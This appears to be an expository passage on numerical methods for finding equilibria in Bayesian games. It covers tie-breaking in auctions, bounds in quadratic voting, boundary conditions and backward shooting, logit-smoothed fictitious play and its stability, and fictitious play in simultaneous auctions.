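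If ties pay nothing, a bid earns money only when the rival bids less. In the same auction, a bid of 0.1 then always earns 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A bid of 0.2 earns more than this only if the rival's high type has bid 0.1 in more than 25% of past play. When that happens, high types stop bidding 0.1, and its share of past play falls until 0.2 no longer earns more. The share of 0.1 settles first, and then the shares of the higher bids can settle one after another.

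Heymann's proof follows a similar order, from the lowest value to the highest. It shows that continuous-time fictitious play converges under this rule for two symmetric bidders with independent values from a finite list. The change does not help iterated best response. In the game with values 0 and 1, it still climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 and falls back.

### What the altered rule costs

Heymann and Mertikopoulos concede that giving the item to nobody when bids tie is hard to justify in an application. This rule also adds equilibria that make no sense in the original auction. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) notes that everyone can bid the highest allowed amount in equilibrium. In Heymann's example, both bidders have a value of 1/2 and can bid only 0 or 1. If both bid 1, they tie and pay nothing, and neither gains by switching to 0. If ties were split evenly,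 each would lose 1/4 on average. Heymann's theorem therefore requires everyone to bid strictly below their value.

The remaining cost is that the program solves a slightly different game. Heymann proves that the limit is an ε-equilibrium of the auction with an even split, for every type, where

ε = ½ · max (v − b) · q(b).

Here q(b) is the probability that a rival bids b, and the maximum is over all values v and bids b up to v. The bound is small when no single bid is likely, but it can overstate the possible gain. In the auction with three positive bids, it gives 1/3 because two thirds of rivals bid 0, although no high type would gain by bidding 0 too. Under the altered rule, high types end up bidding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities of 25%, 32% and 43%. With ties split evenly, a high type could gain only about 0.005 by deviating from this strategy.

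The cycle under the even split is hardly worse by this measure. At every point on it, a high type could gain between 0.005 and 0.008, about 1% of her equilibrium payoff of 0.646. On such a coarse grid, the altered rule stops the strategies from moving but barely reduces ε. The error under the altered rule shrinks as the grid becomes finer. In the game with values 0 and 1, a high type could gain about 0.01 with steps of 0.1, and at most about h/4 with small steps of size h.

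## Bounds and boundary conditions

A program needs a fixed range of actions to search, and this range also keeps strategies from growing without bound. A range derived from the payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged, but with a guessed range the program may report a strategy that looks like an equilibrium only because it never tested actions outside the range.

### Limits that follow from the payoffs

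Quadratic voting lets a group choose whether to adopt a proposal. Each voter buys any number of votes v, negative if she is against, and pays v². The sign of the total V decides. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl analyse it as a Bayesian game with N voters. In the model of Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, a voter's type is her value u, which is negative if she opposes the proposal, and her payoff is

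Ψ(V) · u − v².

The function Ψ rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as the total increases from −δ to δ, where δ is small.

Whatever the others do, a voter who buys nothing gets at least −|u|, and a voter who buys v votes gets at most |u| − v². Buying v votes is therefore worse than buying none whenever

v² > 2|u|.

A voter with a value of 1 should never buy more than about 1.41 votes. Ruling out larger purchases doesn't change the equilibria or the path of iterated best response, apart from the starting strategy, because such purchases are never a best response. Lalley and Weyl use this bound in their proof that an equilibrium exists, which relies on a theorem of Reny's for payoffs that are bounded below.

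The argument works because the other voters can change a voter's payoff by at most 2|u|, while the cost of votes has no upper bound. It fails in the quantity-setting game if outputs can be negative. For any output q, however large, rivals could then produce a negative total that makes q the best response.

### Oscillation inside the limit

Such a limit rules out divergence but not oscillation. Write S for the other voters' total and ψ for the slope of Ψ. A best response satisfies

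2v = u · E[ψ(S + v)].

If values average zero and the group is large, Lalley and Weyl prove that equilibrium votes are nearly proportional to values, v ≈ βu, with a multiplier β that shrinks like N^(−1/4). Suppose everyone currently uses some multiplier β. Then S is roughly normal with standard deviation βσ√(N − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the values. Since Ψ rises by 2 in all, E[ψ] is about twice the density of S at zero, and the best response has the multiplier

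c/β, where c = 1/(σ√(2π(N − 1))).

Each voter buys few votes when the others buy many, because a close result is then unlikely, and buys many when the others buy few. If all voters update simultaneously, β therefore returns to its starting value after two rounds, unless it starts at its equilibrium value of √c and stays there.

In the exact game the oscillation fades, because a large purchase is a little less likely to tip the result than this approximation assumes. But it fades slowly. With 101 voters, values uniform on [−1,1] and a steep Ψ, the multiplier goes from 0.50 to roughly 0.14, 0.46, 0.15 and 0.42, while the equilibrium is near 0.26. An update weight of 1/2 changes the map to

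β → (β + c/β)/2,

which is the ancient rule for computing the square root of c. From 0.50 it gives 0.32, 0.27 and 0.26.

Updating one voter at a time also helps, and in the same approximation it converges from starting points near the equilibrium if there are at least three voters. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Quadratic Voting*, a preliminary draft, used this method to compute equilibria for two to ten voters, starting from u/2. For each update, they drew 500,000 values for each of the other voters, smoothed the resulting distribution of vote totals with a polynomial, and solved the first-order condition at 5,000 values. They stopped when every voter's strategy had moved by less than 0.005, or after 8N updates, which they counted as a failure to converge. They never found two different equilibria for the same distribution of values. For ten voters with normally distributed values, the strategy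 was almost a straight line, although voters with extreme values bought fewer votes per unit of value.

### The jump in large groups

Lalley and Weyl checked that the first-order condition had only one solution in their final results. In large groups it can have more than one, and the equilibrium strategy then jumps from one solution to another.

Suppose the average value μ is positive, so that most large groups gain from the proposal. The 2018 paper proves that, if Ψ is steep enough and N is large, nearly every voter buys about

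αu/(μN)

votes, where α does not depend on N. These purchases add up to about α. The exceptions are opponents whose values lie extremely close to the lowest possible value, in a range with a width of order 1/N². Each of these extremists buys enough votes to bring the total down from α to some level w at or just below zero.

An extremist with the lowest value u₀ gains (1 − Ψ(w)) · |u₀| from changing the outcome and pays (α − w)². The value of α makes these equal. If the total were lower, many opponents would find it worthwhile to reverse the outcome. If it were higher, nobody would, a close result would be almost impossible, and supporters would have no reason to buy votes. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl 2015) explains that voters keep buying because extremists might exist, although the probability that a group contains one is only of order 1/N. When Ψ is very steep, an extremist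 buys about √(2|u₀|) votes (Lalley and Weyl 2015, *Quadratic Voting*), which is also the largest purchase the payoffs allow.

A tighter limit would therefore change the equilibrium for everyone. Suppose the lowest value is −1, so that α is about 1.41, and a program caps purchases at one vote. The cap directly affects only a tiny fraction of types. But supporters would need a total of only about 1 vote to be safe from reversal, so by the same reasoning nearly everyone would buy about 30% fewer votes.

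A grid of types can distort the result too. With a thousand voters, the extremists' range has a width on the order of a millionth, much narrower than the 0.0004 spacing of 5,000 grid points on [−1,1]. If the program joins the points with straight lines, it spreads the jump over a whole grid interval and makes large purchases far too common.

Cutting off the tails of the value distribution is another common simplification. The 2014 draft solves the game with values between −u* and u*, and lets every type beyond the cut-off copy the type at the cut-off. It proves that this gives an ε-equilibrium on average over types if u* is large enough. For normally distributed values, the program cut the range at 5.8 standard deviations, which excludes fewer than one value in 100 million.

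In a large group, however, the average gain can be tiny even if the rare extremists' strategies are wrong. Weyl estimates that if the probability of a value beyond −u falls like 1/u³, the value at which voters become extremists grows like √N. With a fixed cut-off, the extremists in a large enough group instead have values just inside it. Since α is then about √(2u*), quadrupling the cut-off would double everyone's purchases.

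### Assumed limits and the widening test

Auction programs often forbid bids above the bidder's value. Such a bid earns nothing if it loses and a negative amount if it wins, so a bid equal to the value is always at least as good. The rule therefore cannot create an equilibrium, but it can remove one in which a bidder bids above value and never wins, because such a bid costs nothing. In the earlier auction in whole cents, where Alice's value is 1, Bob's is 2 and ties go to Alice, it is an equilibrium for Alice to bid 1.50 and Bob 1.51 if bids above value are allowed. The rule removes that equilibrium but keeps the one with bids of 1.00 and 1.01.

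An arbitrary cap can create a false equilibrium. Suppose a program searches for bids in the uniform two-bidder auction only up to B, where B is below 1/2, and a coin toss settles ties. In the capped game, bidders with values below some threshold t bid v/2, and the rest bid B. At the threshold, bidding t/2 wins with probability t, and bidding B wins with probability (1 + t)/2. Setting the payoffs equal gives

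t²/2 = (t − B)(1 + t)/2,

so t = B/(1 − B).

| Cap on bids | Types that bid the cap | What the highest type could gain by bidding just above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | above 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | above 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 or more | none | nothing |

If the program also checks for profitable deviations only up to B, it finds none and reports an exact equilibrium. The cap even hides the lack of a best response described in the previous section, because nobody can bid above a cluster of bids at the cap.

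The remedy is to widen the range, solve again and see whether the solution moves. Here it moves until the cap reaches 1/2, and then stays at v/2. In the example of two partners who each want to put in twice the other's effort, one equilibrium always lies at the limit and moves with it, so only the equilibrium at zero stays the same as the range widens.

A solution can be false even if none of its actions are at the edge of the allowed range. Suppose the others' votes in quadratic voting add up to 1, and a voter with u = −1 may buy at most half a vote either way. With a steep Ψ, her best choice in that range is to buy nothing, which gives her −1. But slightly more than one vote against would defeat the proposal and give her about 0. This cannot happen if payoffs are concave in a player's own action, because an action that is best within the range and not at its edge is then best among all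 actions. Otherwise, the program has to search for deviations over a much wider range than it uses for strategies.

Some limits are part of the game, and solutions at their edge are genuine. Firms really cannot produce negative quantities, even though that floor can create a cycle. A reserve price is also a real rule, and it affects even bidders who would have bid more than the reserve anyway. In the uniform auction, the equilibrium condition (v · s(v))′ = v still holds for bidders above a reserve of r, but the lowest participating type now bids s(r) = r. Integrating from there gives

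s(v) = v/2 + r²/(2v).

With a reserve of 1/2, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.625 instead of 0.5. The reserve changes only the boundary condition of the differential equation.

### End conditions when bidders differ

Asymmetric auctions have one such equation for each bidder. As before, let x₁(b) and x₂(b) be the values at which the two bidders bid b, with distributions F₁ and F₂ and densities f₁ and f₂. The first-order conditions are

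x₁′ = F₁(x₁) / (f₁(x₁) · (x₂ − b)),
x₂′ = F₂(x₂) / (f₂(x₂) · (x₁ − b)).

*Learning in repeated auctions* gives two boundary conditions. Bidders with the lowest value bid that value, because they almost never win and would profit from slightly raising any lower bid. Bidders with the highest values share one maximum bid b̄, because a bidder whose highest bid exceeded her rival's could lower it and still win for certain. This maximum is unknown at the start.

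If the bidders' lowest values differ, the condition at the bottom applies to the lowest type with a chance of winning. Suppose bidder 1's values are uniform on [0,1], bidder 2's values start at 0.5, and types of bidder 1 who never win bid their values. Bidder 2's lowest type then maximises (0.5 − b) · b and bids 0.25. Bidder 1 also bids 0.25 when her value is 0.25, and never wins with a lower value. The condition at the top can fail with three bidders. If two have values up to 3 and the third has values up to 1, the third will not match the others' highest bids.

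For uniform values on [0, a₁] and [0, a₂], the two end conditions determine b̄ directly. The equations become (x₂ − b)x₁′ = x₁ and (x₁ − b)x₂′ = x₂, and adding them gives

(x₁x₂)′ = (b(x₁ + x₂))′.

So x₁x₂ − b(x₁ + x₂) is constant, and it is zero at the bottom. At the top it is a₁a₂ − b̄(a₁ + a₂), which gives

b̄ = a₁a₂/(a₁ + a₂).

In Vickrey's example, with values up to 1 and 2, this is 2/3. For most other distributions, a program has to search for b̄.

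### Backward shooting

Heymann and Mertikopoulos credit Robert Marshall and three co-authors with the first general numerical method for these auctions, published in 1994. The standard approach since then has been backward shooting. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) describes the steps: guess b̄, solve the equations downwards from the highest values, and adjust the guess until the solution reaches the lowest value.

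The symmetric uniform auction shows how this works and why it is unstable. Without a condition at the bottom, the solutions are

s(v) = v/2 + k/v,

where k is the error in the guess for b̄. If k is 0.001, the bid is too high by 0.001 at the top, by 0.01 at a value of 0.1, and by more below that. At a value of about 0.045 the bid equals the value, and the solver cannot continue because it would have to divide by zero. If k is −0.001, the bid instead falls to zero at about the same value. The program can therefore lower b̄ when the path meets the line where bids equal values, and raise it when bids reach zero too early.

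This search finds the highest bid accurately but leaves large errors at low values. Coming within 0.001 of the lowest value requires a guess for b̄ that is correct to about 0.0000005. More bidders make the problem worse, because with n bidders the error grows like 1/vⁿ⁻¹. With ten bidders, it is 512 times as large when the value has fallen from 1 to 1/2. Wang, Shen and Zuo found the same pattern in experiments, where backward shooting did well if they needed only the highest bid but could go wrong elsewhere. Their algorithm for values from a finite list avoids the instability by using the known structure of the equilibrium.

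Starting from the bottom is no better. Both bidders in Vickrey's example bid almost exactly half their value near zero, so the values x₁ and x₂ at a given bid are almost equal. They differ by only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at a bid of 0.001, but by 1 at the highest bid. Near zero, the difference grows like the cube of the bid, and a forward solver magnifies any rounding error in it at the same rate.

### Solving for all bids at once

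Boundary-value methods treat the values at all grid points as unknowns and solve for them together, including the boundary conditions as equations, which avoids shooting. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021) adapts one such method, published by Gadi Fibich and Nir Gavish in 2011, to auctions where the lowest bid wins. It converts the problem into an ordinary first-price auction, solves that, and converts the result back.

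*Optimising football transfer strategy under budget constraints* (2026) also solves for all grid points together. It starts by guessing that each club's value x exceeds its bid b by a constant, chosen to satisfy the lower boundary condition. This keeps x − b positive, so the solver doesn't divide by zero at the start. The program accepts a solution only if values never fall as bids rise.

With independent values, increasing bid functions also guarantee that the first-order condition identifies a true best response. If G(b) is the probability that bidder 1 wins with a bid of b, the slope of her expected payoff at value v is

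(v − x₁(b)) · G′(b).

This is positive below her equilibrium bid and negative above it, so no distant bid can be better.

A third approach is to write each bid function as a formula with adjustable coefficients. *The Option Value of Contract Duration* (2024) does this for US timber auctions with two kinds of bidder, loggers and sawmills. It treats the common highest bid as another unknown, and requires each bidder's bid to rise with the bidder's value and stay below that value.

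### End conditions in an iterated solution

Iterated best response and fictitious play do not need the differential equations, which is an advantage when values are correlated. According to Heymann and Mertikopoulos, methods based on those equations require independent values. But when the end conditions apply, they are useful for checking an iterated solution.

Comparing the bidders' highest bids also measures the error. If one bidder's highest bid is 0.67 and the other's is 0.60, the first could bid just above 0.60, still be sure of winning, and save almost 0.07, so ε for her highest type is at least about 0.07.

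At the lowest values, the boundary condition can reveal errors that barely change the payoffs. In the uniform auction, a bidder with a value of 0.01 should bid 0.005, which earns her only 0.00005 on average. If the stopping rule is ε = 0.0001, any bid from zero to her full value passes. For two uniform distributions that start at zero, the program can also check that x₁x₂ = b(x₁ + x₂) at every bid, not only at the ends.

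A program can also impose a boundary condition during the iteration. The best response to a rival who bids mV + c is (v + c)/2, as found earlier, so the error in the intercept only halves in each round. If strategies are straight lines and the program requires a bid of zero at a value of zero, it keeps the slope of 1/2, sets the intercept to zero and reaches v/2 in one round. On a grid with a separate bid for each value, the same requirement corrects only the bid at the lowest value.

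An imposed condition, like an assumed bound, can be wrong. For example, requiring the three bidders with values up to 3, 3 and 1 to have the same highest bid would give a false solution. The program should therefore drop the condition at the end and compute one more round of unrestricted best responses. If any type can then gain more than ε by changing its bid, the solution depended on the condition and is not an ε-equilibrium of the auction.

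## Smoothing the best response

An exact best response can change completely when a rival's strategy changes only slightly, as it does at every switch in Shapley's game. A smoothed best response changes gradually. It gives every action some probability, and better actions more of it. In the most common version, the logit response, an action with expected payoff uᵢ has probability

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

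The noise level τ is in the same units as the payoffs. An action that earns d more than another is exp(d/τ) times as likely. With τ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 makes an action 2.7 times as likely, and an advantage of 0.5 makes it about 150 times as likely. As τ goes to zero, the logit response becomes the exact best response, and as τ grows, all actions become equally likely. In a Bayesian game, each type has its own expected payoffs and so its own probabilities.

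### Two readings of the noise

One interpretation is that players randomise on purpose. The logit probabilities maximise

Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ − τ Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where the second term is τ times the entropy of the strategy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, describe such terms as the cost of controlling one's own behaviour. Tossing a fair coin is easy, but choosing an action exactly once in a thousand times takes effort.

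The other interpretation comes from *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (Harsanyi, 1973). Each player's payoff from each action includes a small random shock that only that player sees. She chooses her best action without randomising, but her choice looks random to her rivals. If the shocks are independent and the probability of a shock of at most z is exp(−exp(−z/τ − 0.577)), her choices have exactly the logit probabilities. Normally distributed shocks give similar probabilities, but with no simple closed form.

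Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) brought this idea into fictitious play in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*. In matching pennies, the frequencies in exact fictitious play converge, but the players still show the same side for long stretches. With shocks, the probabilities of play in each round can also approach the equilibrium probabilities.

Hofbauer and Hopkins cite a proof that a suitable cost of control can reproduce any response that comes from random shocks. The converse is false, because with five or more actions, replacing the entropy with the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities gives a response that no distribution of shocks can produce.

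### Shapley's game with private shocks

Harsanyi's shocks turn a finite game into a Bayesian game with continuous types. In Shapley's zero-one game, a player's type is a list of three shocks, one for each number. The game then has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which both players choose the number with their highest shock. Each number is chosen with probability one third, so all three have the same expected payoff before the shocks are added, and the number with the highest shock is the best response. Almost every type has a single best response, and neither player randomises.

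Exact fictitious play in this Bayesian game is the same process as smoothed fictitious play in the original game, because a player's expected payoff depends only on how often the rival chooses each action. To see whether it converges, let a be the small deviations of player 1's three action frequencies from one third, and b those of player 2's, so each set sums to zero. Near equal probabilities, changing the three actions' payoffs by amounts that sum to zero changes their logit probabilities by 1/(3τ) times those amounts.

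Player 1's payoff from a number is the frequency with which player 2 chooses it. Player 2's payoff from a number is the frequency with which player 1 chooses the next number up, counting 1 as the number after 3. In continuous time, the deviations therefore follow

da/dt = b/(3τ) − a,
db/dt = Ra/(3τ) − b,

where R shifts the three entries of a by one place. Shifting three times changes nothing, so the eigenvalues of R are cube roots of 1. Because the deviations add up to zero, only the two complex roots, e^(±2πi/3), matter. A deviation that grows at rate μ must satisfy

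(μ + 1)² = e^(±2πi/3)/(9τ²),

which gives

μ = −1 ± (1/(3τ)) · e^(±iπ/3).

The real part of e^(iπ/3) is 1/2, so the largest real part of μ is −1 + 1/(6τ). The equilibrium is locally stable exactly when this is negative, that is, when τ > 1/6.

The failure that Shapley found can therefore also occur in games with private information. When the private shocks are small enough that τ is below 1/6, the equilibrium is unstable, even though it is now a pure equilibrium of a game with a continuum of types.

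In *A Review of Smooth Fictitious Play and Fictitious Play in Repeated Games*, Kang simulated smoothed fictitious play in this game at five noise levels. Play cycled at 0.004, 0.05 and 0.15, spiralled slowly inwards at 0.2, and converged quickly at 0.25. With weights of 1/(t + 1), a small error changes roughly like t to the power −1 + 1/(6τ), apart from the effects of random draws. The eigenvalue test for damping also gives the constant weights that converge from nearby starts:

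| Noise level τ | Small errors in fictitious play | Constant weights that converge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | grow like t^2.33 | none |
| 0.15 | grow like t^0.11 | none |
| 0.2 | shrink like t^(−0.17) | below 0.16 |
| 0.25 | shrink like t^(−0.33) | below 0.46 |
| 0.5 | shrink like t^(−0.67) | all, including 1 |

Just above the threshold, convergence is very slow. At τ = 0.2, reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many rounds.

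In *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Williams (2018) proves the instability below 1/6, confirming a conjecture by Fudenberg and Kreps. For normally distributed shocks, Williams proves instability when their standard deviation is below 0.0821, and treats this value as the border between instability and stability. If so, shocks with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the equilibrium payoff of 1/3 could stabilise the equilibrium.

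The same linearisation, however, gives a higher border. With normal shocks of standard deviation σ, the factor 1/(3τ) becomes 3/(4√π · σ). The equilibrium is stable only if this is below 2, so the border is at σ = 3/(8√π), or about 0.21. This is close to the logit case, where the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.214 at τ = 1/6. Stabilising this game takes shocks with a standard deviation almost two thirds as large as the equilibrium payoff.

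In other games, the shape of the distribution can matter more. Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *Learning purified mixed equilibria*, find that the stability of mixed equilibria in 3×3 games often depends on the distribution of the shocks. Hofbauer and Hopkins find that the only mixed equilibria of two-player games that are stable for every kind of smoothing they consider are those of games equivalent to zero-sum games. Such games can be made zero-sum by rescaling each player's payoffs and adding amounts that the player cannot influence.

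In these games, smoothed play in continuous time converges to the same point from every start. It therefore converges in games like Moon's, where exact fictitious play keeps moving among many equilibria and never stops at one. In Moon's example, player 1's probability of Top settles at 1/2 under smoothed play.

### How far smoothing moves the equilibrium

Symmetry keeps the equilibrium of Shapley's game at one third for every τ, so a program can use enough noise to stabilise it and still get the exact answer. Smoothing usually moves the equilibrium. Kang gives an example with two actions per player and these payoffs, player 1's first:

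| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −10, 5 | 2, −2 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses Top with probability 0.222, and player 2 chooses Left with probability 0.214. In the smoothed equilibrium that Kang reports, which corresponds to τ = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.167 and 0.272. At this smoothed equilibrium, each player could gain about 0.13 by switching to the better action.

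With finitely many actions, there is a simple limit on this gain. The logit response maximises payoff plus τ times entropy, and the entropy of a strategy with k actions lies between 0 and ln k. Switching to the best action can therefore raise the payoff by at most

τ ln k.

In the example, this limit is 0.35. In a Bayesian game, the limit applies type by type, so a smoothed equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium for each type, with ε = τ ln k.

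This gain is an error only if the noise was added to help the computation. If the noise is part of the players' actual payoffs, the smoothed equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of their game.

### Which mixed equilibria smoothed play can reach

Reducing τ makes the smoothed equilibrium more accurate but the response more sensitive. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the smoothed equilibrium is at 1/2 for every τ, and the eigenvalues of the response there are ±i/τ. By the earlier test, a constant weight w converges from nearby starts if

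w < 2τ²/(1 + τ²).

The weight must be below 0.02 for τ = 0.1 and below 0.005 for τ = 0.05, so halving the noise requires cutting the weight to about a quarter and running about four times as many rounds.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) shows when this exchange of speed for accuracy is possible. It covers damped smoothed best responses, including many besides the logit response, in finite games with any number of players. In such a game, a player's expected payoff is linear in her own probabilities, so her smoothed response does not depend on her own current strategy. The matrix that describes how responses react to small changes in strategies therefore has zeros on its diagonal blocks, so its eigenvalues sum to zero.

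The real parts of the eigenvalues sum to zero, so if any is nonzero, at least one is positive. The eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to 1/τ as τ falls, so this positive real part eventually exceeds 1, and then no amount of damping can stabilize the iteration. Damping can work at every τ only if all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as in matching pennies. In Shapley's game they are ±(1/(3τ)) · e^(±iπ/3), with real parts of ±1/(6τ), so damping stops working when τ falls to 1/6.

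So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every smoothing they allow. Suppose a game has only one equilibrium, every action has positive probability in it, and the eigenvalue condition holds both there and at all nearby profiles. Then for every small τ, damped play that starts close enough to the smoothed equilibrium converges to it if the weight is at most of order τ². Reducing the gain from deviating to order τ takes on the order of 1/τ² rounds, so with τ chosen to suit T, the gain after T rounds is of order 1/√T, both up to logarithmic factors.

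If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some smoothings make it unstable at every weight once τ is small enough. So and Ma suspect that almost all smoothings have this effect, but they have not proved it. They also extend the convergence result to equilibria with unused actions, as long as every unused action is strictly worse than those in use.

The paper's title refers to a connection between stability and the players' joint interests. So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium and all nearby profiles are uniformly stable, no small joint change of strategies can make every player better off, after subtracting the parts of each payoff that the player cannot influence. At Shapley's equilibrium, such a change exists. Each player expects 1/3 there, but each would expect 1/2 if player 2 always chose 1 and player 1 chose 1 or 2 with equal probability. Small steps from the equilibrium toward these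 strategies also benefit both players.

Smoothed fictitious play fails to settle at mixed equilibria of coordination games for a similar reason. Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, prove that in almost all potential games with two actions per player, smoothed fictitious play with small enough τ ends near a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Kang tested this in a game where two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. From some starts, the action frequencies in exact fictitious play approach the mixed equilibrium of one half each, while the players choose different actions in every round and earn nothing. In 1,000 runs with τ = 0.005, smoothed play never settled at this equilibrium.

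### Continuous actions

When actions are real numbers, the sum in the logit formula becomes an integral, and the smoothed response is a probability density:

p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / ∫ exp(u(b)/τ) db.

On an unbounded set of actions, this density exists only if the integral is finite, so payoffs must fall fast enough for extreme actions. In quadratic voting, the cost v² keeps the integral finite at every noise level. In the game where the larger number wins, payoffs do not fall, so there is no smoothed response, just as there may be no exact one. If u(a) falls like −c ln a for large a, the integral is finite only when the noise level τ is below c.

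The density can exist when an exact best response does not, because a jump at a single bid does not affect an integral. A bidder who wants to bid just above a cluster therefore has a smoothed response. But bids can still climb. In the auction where two bidders have values of 0 or 1, suppose that everyone with value 1 bids 0.1. With τ = 0.01, a smoothed response puts nearly all its probability just above 0.1, and its average bid is 0.11. The best bid against that response is about 0.14.

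Smoothing does not stop overshooting in the quantity-setting game either. If outputs can be any real numbers, a firm's expected profit is a constant minus (q − q*)², where q* is its exact best response. The smoothed response is then a normal distribution with mean q* and variance τ/2. Since a rival's best response depends only on mean output, the mean follows the same path as it does without noise, and with four firms it diverges at every noise level.

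With a floor of zero, noise does help, because the floor cuts off part of the distribution and makes mean output less sensitive to q*. If the four firms have equal costs, undamped play converges from nearby starts once τ exceeds about 0.05A². At that level, mean output is 0.215A instead of 0.2A, and each firm could gain about 0.018A² by always producing its best quantity. That gain is almost half of the 0.04A² each firm earns in the exact equilibrium. A constant weight below 0.8 stabilises the same game without either error.

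In an auction, a noise level that suits some types can be too high for others. In the uniform auction against a rival who bids half his value, a bidder with value v who bids b instead of the optimal v/2 loses 2(b − v/2)² in expected payoff. Her smoothed bids are therefore roughly normal around v/2, with a standard deviation of √τ/2, or 0.05 for τ = 0.01. With value 0.8, she loses on average about 0.005 of a possible 0.32. With value 0.1, her optimal bid is 0.05, the same size as the noise, and she loses on average about 0.0036 of a possible 0.005.

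The choice of grid also affects the result. The logit formula gives equally good bids the same probability, so doubling the number of grid points in one range of bids roughly doubles that range's weight relative to the others. An exact best response does not have this problem. To approximate the continuous density on an uneven grid, a program must multiply each bid's weight by the width of the interval that bid represents.

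*Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets* (Perkins and Leslie, 2014) proves convergence for two-player zero-sum games in which each player chooses a number from a closed, bounded interval and payoffs are Lipschitz continuous. In each round, the players draw actions from their logit densities against the distribution of past play, then add those actions to the record with a weight that shrinks like 1/t. The recorded distributions converge weakly, with probability 1, to the set of smoothed equilibria.

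An earlier model by Chen and White required players to spread each observed action into a symmetric bump around it. Perkins and Leslie point out that this is impossible for an action at the edge of the interval, and their version records the exact action instead.

One of their examples is a continuous matching pennies game, where players choose x and y in [0,1] and player 2 pays player 1 (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2). It has infinitely many equilibria, including one where each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, but only one smoothed equilibrium, where both choose uniformly from the interval. In another example, members of a population choose how aggressive to be in a contest, from 0 to 1. For the parameters they simulate, average aggression is 1/4 in every exact equilibrium and about 0.259 in the smoothed equilibrium at τ = 0.005.

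These theorems apply to few Bayesian games. In them, each action is a single number, whereas a player with private information needs an action for every type. The Lipschitz condition also rules out the jumps that occur in a first-price auction.

Lahkar and Riedel (2015), in *The logit dynamic for games with continuous strategy sets*, study the continuous-time version. They show that smoothed equilibria exist and approach an exact equilibrium as τ goes to zero. They also prove that play starting from a distribution with a bounded density converges to smoothed equilibria in potential games and in negative semidefinite games, which include symmetric zero-sum games. Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie (2017), in *Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets*, give a reinforcement-learning algorithm that converges in potential games with continuous actions.

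Stability is less likely in games where firms undercut one another. In *The Continuous Logit Dynamic and Price Dispersion*, Lahkar and Riedel (2014) apply the logit dynamic to a model in which sellers of the same good charge different prices. Finite approximations suggest that the model's smoothed equilibrium is unstable, in which case the spread of prices would be part of a cycle.

### Lowering the noise gradually

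To get both stability and accuracy, one can start with a large τ, let play settle, and then reduce τ in small steps, starting each time from the previous result. In matching pennies this works if the weight stays well below 2τ². Fictitious play's weights are about 1/t, so τ must fall more slowly than 1/√t, for example as t^(−1/4).

In Shapley's game, play would approach the equilibrium while τ is above 1/6 and move away once τ falls below it, because any remaining error would then grow. A program can avoid this by solving the smoothed equilibrium conditions directly, for example with Newton's method. Newton's method can be used because the logit response is differentiable, and it does not need the equilibrium to be stable.

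When a game has several equilibria, lowering τ can also lead to a worse one. Williams uses a coordination game in which both players get 3 if they choose action 1 and 4 if they choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 2 and the other gets 0. With enough noise, there is only one smoothed equilibrium, in which both choose action 1 slightly more often because it is better against a rival who chooses at random. As τ falls, this equilibrium moves steadily towards the one where both always choose action 1 and get 3, so a program that follows it never finds the one where both get 4.

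Keeping the noise and using a small constant weight favours the same outcome. If players draw their actions at random, an unusual run of draws occasionally moves them from one equilibrium to the other. Williams shows that the average wait for such a move grows exponentially as the weight shrinks. In symmetric games with two actions, players spend almost all their time near the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure of the rival's choice. Here, that is the equilibrium with a payoff of 3.

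*Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play* studies the consistency of play in which τ goes to zero over time. Play is consistent if, in the long run, a player earns on average at least as much as the best single action would have earned against the rival's actual choices. Consistent play need not converge to an equilibrium. Play on Shapley's cycle, for example, is consistent because the best single actions in hindsight would have earned the players about as much as they actually get.

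## How the procedures perform in auctions

The general convergence theorems do not cover first-price auctions or most auctions for several items, so the evidence that repeated best response works there comes mainly from computations. The first computations, such as Reeves and Wellman's exact solutions, covered small two-player games. Later programs handled more bidders, more items and correlated values, and their answers had to be checked without a formula for the equilibrium.

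### Recovering a strategy from averaged play

*Computing pure Bayesian-Nash equilibria in games with finite actions and continuous types* (Rabinovich, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2013) applied fictitious play to bidders in several simultaneous auctions. An earlier attempt at this problem had used iterated best response, and the strategies never converged.

The bidders' types are continuous and independent, and bids come from a finite list, so the program can keep a record of bid frequencies instead of strategies. In each round, it adds the bid frequencies of a best response to this record.

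Against a given record, the expected payoff from a bid is the bidder's type times a number that depends on what she is likely to win, minus her expected payment, so its graph against her type is a straight line. At each type, the best response is the bid whose line is highest. This divides the types into intervals, with one bid for each.

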